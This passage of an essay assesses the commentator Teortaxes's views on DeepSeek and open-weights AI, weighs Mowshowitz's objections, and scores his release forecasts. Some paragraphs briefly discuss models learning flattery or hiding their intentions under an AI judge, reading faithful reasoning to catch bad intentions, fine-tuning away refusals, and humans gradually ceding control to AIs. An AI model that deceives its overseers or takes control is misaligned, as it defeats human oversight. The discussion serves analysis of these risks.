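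Teortaxes answered that both copies should be rewarded for being "very nice" and that it would then be "mostly smooth sailing", but then conceded that this "might be harder than I put it".

Mowshowitz wrote that he laughed at the end. He agreed that it would be harder, and said that even getting both copies to be nice would not be enough. He thought somebody would have to make a real attempt at alignment even if it turned out to be relatively easy, though he didn't claim the problem was hopeless.

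He is right that the answer skips the hard part, because a reward for niceness needs a judge. In RLHF the judges are people, or a model trained to imitate their judgements. Without people, another AI has to decide what counts as nice, and the models in training will learn whatever that AI scores highly, which could include flattery or hiding their intentions. It also isn't clear what Teortaxes would want the judge to reward. Within days of the exchange, Teortaxes praised R1 for caring only about the problem, not the user, like a smart, helpful friend "who's kind of a jerk".

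Teortaxes didn't take up Davis's second suggestion, which would have made a better reply. If a model's written reasoning is faithful, meaning it reflects how the model actually reaches its answer, people can read it and catch bad intentions. R1 showed its reasoning to users, and DeepSeek mostly didn't grade that reasoning in training, which reduced the pressure to make it look good. This doesn't guarantee that the reasoning is faithful, but it is a start.

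Although enthusiastic about AI, Teortaxes has worried that it will make many people unemployable. This concern complicates the case for open weights, because an employer can replace staff with a free model as easily as with an expensive one, and probably sooner.

In February 2026, when the US government moved against Anthropic, Teortaxes wrote about "unaligned utilitarians" losing to the state. Safety researchers call an AI "unaligned" when its goals differ from those of the people it is supposed to serve. Teortaxes mockingly applied the word to the researchers themselves, or at least to the company most associated with them. Presumably the point was that people who had planned to build powerful AI and steer it for the general good had discovered that the government had more power than they did. The post may be gloating, a warning, or both. If Teortaxes opposes centralised power, a government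 that forces an AI lab to submit should be more worrying than the lab itself.

In these posts, Teortaxes sees the danger as coming from the people and institutions that control AI, and writes much less about the possibility that nobody will control it. No post on the likelihood of human extinction, or on a particular safety law, seems to have been quoted widely enough to show where Teortaxes stands on either.

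### The case against open weights

Mowshowitz has made the best opposing case. He aimed it at open-weights enthusiasts in general, but most of it applies to Teortaxes.

He starts from the fact that nobody can take back published weights. Anyone with a copy can also undo the lab's safety training by training the model a little further until it stops refusing requests, which Mowshowitz calls trivial. People can add capabilities too. Since turning V3 into R1 had cost so little, he concluded that releasing a base model now amounts to releasing its reasoning version. So a lab that publishes weights has to consider everything the model could become in the hands of anyone, including people who want help with a biological weapon or who tell it to take over the world for fun.

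He says the only real protection so far has been that the models aren't capable enough to do the worst of these things. The other protection people propose is that good users will have better AI, or more of it, than bad ones. That would work only if defence is about as easy as attack and good users keep their lead indefinitely.

Mowshowitz worries more about people gradually handing control to AIs than about malicious users. He argues that this would happen even if everyone had a very capable AI and nobody wished anyone harm. A company that let its AI make decisions would outcompete one that waited for human approval, so other companies would have to do the same, as would armies and governments. In his view, decentralising power empowers humans only as long as they are the most capable actors, and empowers AIs once they are more capable.

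This criticism addresses the weak point in Teortaxes's slogan, which puts "humans and AGIs" on the same side. Mowshowitz made it most sharply about the technology analyst Ben Thompson. Mowshowitz was astonished that intelligent people worried so much about the wrong humans having too much power that they couldn't imagine no humans having any.

Mowshowitz's argument has limits. A government can't delete every copy of a model, but it could make hosting one illegal, and he accepts that most companies, researchers and ordinary users would then stop using it. A ban would not stop determined criminals or a sufficiently capable AI. His argument is also about future models, and he told his readers not to panic about R1. It also doesn't solve the problem Teortaxes starts from, because if nobody publishes the weights, only a few companies and governments will have them. Mowshowitz wants cooperation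 with China, more transparency from the labs and much more work on alignment, but he admits that cooperation has been hard to make progress on.

DeepSeek has done little to help its defenders. It signed a non-binding Chinese safety commitment that covers testing and research into loss of control, with the results to be made public. Mowshowitz called this a good sign in January 2025, but in December he found that the V3.2 paper didn't mention safety testing, even to explain why DeepSeek considered it unnecessary.

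The best answer in Teortaxes's own posts is the line about stealing fire until human autonomy improves. The reason it gives for accepting some risk is that people who depend on a few labs for the most important technology in the world are not free. Anyone who thinks that such dependence is likely and lasting, and that an AI takeover is remote, can reasonably side with Teortaxes. But the line doesn't address Mowshowitz's objection that humans may not keep control of the technology. To answer that, Teortaxes would need a reason to expect widely distributed AGIs to take the side of humans. The closest Teortaxes comes is suggesting to Davis that the models be rewarded for being very nice.

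## Which of Teortaxes's predictions proved right?

Teortaxes has been better at predicting what DeepSeek would work on than what it would release, or when. The evidence is limited to about a dozen forecasts, most of them from a few days in January 2025.

The table below covers only dated posts that are specific enough to check. A conditional forecast counts as untestable if its condition was never met. None of the posts gave a probability, so nobody can work out from them whether Teortaxes is overconfident.

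The posts are not a fair sample either. They survive because somebody, usually Mowshowitz, quoted them. Writers prefer to quote bold posts, so the sample may make the account look more reckless than it is. But Mowshowitz quoted the posts when they were new, so he can't have picked them for turning out right or wrong.

| Forecast | Date | What happened | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| A "very smart V3.5 soon" | January 2025 | DeepSeek updated V3 in March, then released V3.1 and V3.2 | Wrong as worded |
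| Then a "very polished R2" | January 2025 | DeepSeek updated R1 in May and never released an R2 | Wrong |
| The next step is a 32,000-node cluster, not repairs to R1 | January 2025 | DeepSeek repaired R1; no public sign of the cluster | Probably wrong |
| R1's missing features are easy to add | January 2025 | Better function calling by May, more in August | Right |
| An o3-level model in a month, given the compute | January 2025 | DeepSeek remained short of compute | Untestable |
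| "Unlimited context" is the top priority for V4 | January 2025 | V4 shipped with a million tokens | Mostly right |
| Multi-agent training is the next big thing | January 2025 | DeepSeek used a related method for mathematics | Partly right |
| "RLHF dies in 2025" | January 2025 | Labs added a new kind of training and kept RLHF | Wrong |
| R2 or V4 will be DeepSeek's biggest departure from convention | May 2025 | V4 had a new architecture | Probably right |
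| V4 will be "unified out of the box" | August 2025 | V4 has thinking and non-thinking modes in one model | Right |
| Catching up in coding and agentic work takes "one more update" | December 2025 | V4 was still behind | Probably wrong |
| DeepSeek won't be first to AGI but will probably be first to open-source it | December 2025 | Undecided | Open |
| Qwen is "pretty much over" | March 2026 | Alibaba kept releasing models, including Qwen4-Max | Wrong about the lab |

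### V3.5, R2 and the cluster

DeepSeek's (2026) dated list of releases includes neither V3.5 nor R2. After R1, the company updated V3 on 25 March 2025 and R1 on 28 May. It released V3.1 on 21 August, an experimental V3.2 on 29 September and the full V3.2 on 1 December. The preview of V4 came out on 24 April 2026, fifteen months after R1, and the official V4 Pro on 13 August. Three V5 identifiers have appeared in DeepSeek's public code, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek V5 identifiers surface in official Harness code repository* (2026), so the company is unlikely to use the names V3.5 and R2 now.

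Teortaxes didn't see the May update as R2. Mowshowitz's *DeepSeek-r1-0528 Did Not Have a Moment* (2025) quotes the account's view that it was "just what R1 was supposed to be as a product", and shows that Teortaxes was still looking forward to R2. Teortaxes thought DeepSeek had shipped the original V3 and R1 as fast as it could, and that the March and May updates were what the company would have released in the first place with more time and staff. It would therefore be generous to call the March update V3.5 and the May update R2, and say that Teortaxes only got the names wrong.

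The R2 forecast was reasonable when Teortaxes made it, because DeepSeek was working on an R2. A Financial Times report, which Mowshowitz quotes in *DeepSeek v3.1 Is Not Having a Moment*, said that DeepSeek had planned to launch it in May 2025. The authorities had encouraged the company to use Huawei's Ascend chips instead of Nvidia's. Training on them kept running into technical problems, so DeepSeek went back to Nvidia chips for training and kept Huawei's for running the model. The newspaper's sources called these problems the main reason for the delay. This doesn't refute Teortaxes's claim that Beijing didn't understand what it had in R1, since it would presumably have left DeepSeek's use of Nvidia chips alone if it had. Branwen's *‘DeepSeek’ directory* lists another 2025 report, which said that R2 had stalled because Liang was unhappy with its progress.

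By August, DeepSeek also had less need for an R2, since V3.1 had merged the chat and reasoning models. Anyone who expected the two lines to stay separate would have been wrong even if the Huawei chips had worked.

The cluster forecast looks worse. In January 2025 Teortaxes wrote that DeepSeek's next step was building the 32,000-node cluster, not "fixing these petty regressions" in R1. DeepSeek next fixed the regressions, and by May Teortaxes was listing the fixes with approval. The figure of 32,000 nodes is probably imprecise. A node is usually a server with eight chips, so 32,000 nodes would have 256,000 chips, 125 times as many as DeepSeek used to train V3. If Teortaxes meant 32,000 chips, that would still be about 16 times as many as DeepSeek used for V3.

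DeepSeek may have built something like it since, but there is no public evidence that it did. The Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* notes that the V4 report, unlike the V3 paper, doesn't identify the chips DeepSeek used for training. The company was expanding its computing capacity in August 2026, according to AsiaOne's *DeepSeek releases official V4 Pro model as it steps up expansion* (2026), but that was more than a year and a half after Teortaxes called it the next step.

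### Fixing R1 and matching o3

Teortaxes was right that DeepSeek could add R1's missing features without much trouble. The May update improved support for function calling, according to the company's announcement, which Willison (2025) cited in *deepseek-ai/DeepSeek-R1-0528*. At least one user still complained that the model had no function calling, but in August DeepSeek added a strict version of function calling to its developer service. V3.2, released in December, was the company's first model that could use tools while reasoning.

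Software engineering took longer. Epoch AI, a research group that runs its own tests of new models, measured the May update at 33% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems. The model navigated the files competently but often submitted a fix without checking it properly. Teortaxes suspected that Epoch's testing software didn't suit the model. Three months later, DeepSeek reported 66% for V3.1 under testing conditions it chose itself. Mowshowitz doubted that the model was that good because so few people were excited about it.

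Epoch's tests also bear on the claim that DeepSeek could have matched o3 in a month with enough compute. DeepSeek said in May that R1's performance was approaching o3's. The two were close on the hardest tier of a well-known mathematics test, where R1 scored 97% and o3 98%, but nearly every leading model did that well. On a harder set of competition problems, R1 scored 66% and o3 84%. So four months of work with the chips DeepSeek had did not produce an o3-level model. These results don't show what one month with many more chips would have produced, and that can no longer be tested.

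### Technical direction

Teortaxes's most impressive forecast, posted fifteen months before V4's release, was that DeepSeek would make long context its priority for the model. DeepSeek opened its V4 announcement by welcoming users to "the era of cost-effective 1M context length". A million tokens is about eight times V3.1's window, though not "unlimited".

An increase of that size is difficult because of attention, the mechanism that lets a language model connect one part of a text with another. Ordinary attention compares each token with every token before it. The number of comparisons grows with the square of the length, so a window eight times as long needs about 60 times as many. DeepSeek's experimental V3.2 reduced the computation with sparse attention, in which the model attends to only some of the earlier tokens. V4 combined this with a way of compressing the tokens. DeepSeek had therefore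 been working on the problem for at least seven months before V4 came out, which supports Teortaxes's claim about its priorities.

Still, Google had offered a million-token context window since 2024, and any lab trying to catch up would have wanted one. The forecast was informative mainly because Teortaxes predicted that longer context would come first, ahead of features like image generation.

In May 2025 Teortaxes wrote that DeepSeek was reinventing its data, its reinforcement learning and its model architecture, and that R2 or V4 would be its biggest departure from convention so far. Trivium China was unimpressed by V4's performance, but said that DeepSeek had designed a new architecture to get more out of limited compute. It also reported much closer integration with Huawei's chips. These findings fit the forecast well, though there is no agreed way to measure how unconventional a model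 is.

The forecast that V4 would be "unified out of the box" was much safer. Teortaxes made it when V3.1 had just merged general and reasoning models, so it would have been wrong only if DeepSeek had reversed course. The idea was also common by then. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, had said in January 2025 that he thought the two kinds of model would inevitably converge.

Teortaxes was partly right about multi-agent training. In November 2025 DeepSeek published DeepSeekMath-V2, which it trained in a loop where a prover writes proofs and a verifier points out mistakes. As in Teortaxes's proposal, one role in training puts pressure on another. DeepSeek also specified clearly what to reward, which the proposal did not. But the verifier checks finished proofs, while the proposal's Prompter was meant to fix R1's confusion about who had said what.

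For general agentic skill, DeepSeek instead emphasised that it had trained V3.2 on more than 85,000 complex instructions in over 1,800 environments, which are simulated settings where a model can practise tasks. That is much closer to Teortaxes's call for a thousand more engineers to produce varied tasks. The call was advice rather than a forecast, so it isn't in the table, but it was a better guide to what DeepSeek did than the multi-agent post.

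Teortaxes's prediction that "RLHF dies in 2025" was wrong. In a review of the year, which Willison quoted, OpenAI founding member Andrej Karpathy described reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards, in which a program checks whether the model's answer is right, as a new stage that labs had added to their existing training. Labs kept RLHF as one of the existing stages. Even R1, the model that inspired the post, had gone through extra reinforcement learning for helpfulness and harmlessness, as Mowshowitz noted in *On DeepSeek's r1*. Labs still need people's preferences because a program can't check whether an answer is kind or well written. A prediction that RLHF would lose its central place would have been a good one.

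### One more update

In December 2025 Teortaxes thought that closing V3.2's gap with the big American labs in coding and agentic work would "take one more update". The next update was V4, which DeepSeek claimed led all open models in agentic coding. *DeepSeek Is Running Three AI Races at Once* (Thorbecke, 2026) reports that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology tested V4 Pro and found it about eight months behind the American labs, with the gap widening. The institute is part of the US government, which has a stake in the result, but it also judged V4 Pro the most capable Chinese model so far. DeepSeek seems to have agreed that there was work left to do, since it advertised greatly improved agent capabilities when it released the official V4 Pro in August.

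Teortaxes's forecast that DeepSeek will probably be the first to open-source AGI is still unresolved. Teortaxes based it on cheap copying, and DeepSeekMath-V2 is a good example. OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal scores on the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad in July, and by the end of November anyone could download DeepSeekMath-V2, which did the same. But DeepSeek now has more competition. According to the Council on Foreign Relations article, models from Moonshot and Zhipu performed about as well as V4 on most public benchmarks, and Moonshot's Kimi K3 came out three months later. An open-source AGI may well come from another Chinese company instead.

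### Rivals and critics

Teortaxes's predictions about people and companies other than DeepSeek have been poor. Teortaxes predicted that those who spread the rumour about DeepSeek's 50,000 chips would become known as frauds, but they did not. Teortaxes also declared Qwen "pretty much over" in March 2026, but in mid-November Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max and claimed that it rivalled the models of Anthropic and OpenAI, according to Bloomberg's *Alibaba Unveils New Flagship AI Model in Riposte to US Rivals* (2026).

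Teortaxes could reply that the post was about Qwen as a source of open models, and that Alibaba did not publish Qwen4-Max's weights. This is weak support for the forecast, because Alibaba had also kept the weights of earlier Max models private while publishing many smaller models. The forecast would look much better if Alibaba stopped releasing the smaller ones too.

### Forecasts from before R1

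Much of Teortaxes's reputation comes from having recognised DeepSeek early, but no forecast of the company's rise dated 2023 or 2024 seems to survive under the Teortaxes name. Teortaxes's profile claims that he or she has been a fan since 2023. That may well be true, but a later claim doesn't show what Teortaxes expected at the time.

Other people's early judgements are easier to find because they appeared in dated articles. In May 2024, after DeepSeek released V2, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark predicted in *Import AI 372* that "Made in China will be a thing for AI models", as it already was for electric cars and drones (Clark, 2024). *OpenAI Is Doomed*, by the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, reported that V2 beat other open models with a fifth of the compute that Meta had used for Llama 3 70B, and concluded that Chinese companies were now competitive. Dean Ball also says that he first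 wrote about DeepSeek that month. Teortaxes may have been ahead of all three.

### How others did

Nearly everyone who followed DeepSeek in early 2025 expected an R2. Mowshowitz wrote in January that he fully expected both V4 and R2 that year, and that they would far surpass V3 and R1. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a well-known writer on the dangers of AI, already dreaded the day when R2 would put ordinary novelists out of work. So Teortaxes, who followed the company closely, made the same mistake about R2 as people who paid it less attention.

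Mowshowitz was more cautious about how fast DeepSeek would improve. Yishan Wong, a former head of Reddit, compared the company to the early iPhone and SpaceX and expected its next product to be shockingly good. Mowshowitz thought DeepSeek probably didn't belong with them because its American competitors were investing heavily. The quiet reception of every release up to V4 suggests he was right. He had also doubted the o3 claim, because he expected DeepSeek to find ways to make progress, but not that simply or quickly.

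Teortaxes estimated R1's cost more accurately than Mowshowitz did. In May 2025 Teortaxes guessed that DeepSeek had spent "maybe $1M" on turning V3 into R1, about three times the figure DeepSeek later published. Mowshowitz had accepted an estimate from Claude that was seven to ten times DeepSeek's figure.

The best documented forecast was Ball's. He bet that a Chinese lab would replicate o1's reasoning within three months of its release, and Mowshowitz, who saw him make the bet, gave him credit for it. OpenAI released a preview of o1 on 12 September 2024, and DeepSeek released its own preview, R1-Lite, 69 days later. The full R1 came 130 days after the o1 preview, which would have been too late, but only 46 days after the full o1 in December. Although it is unclear which releases should count, the bet had a deadline and someone took the other side. No one took the other side of any of Teortaxes's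 forecasts in the table, and only the one about RLHF had a deadline, and it did not come true in time.
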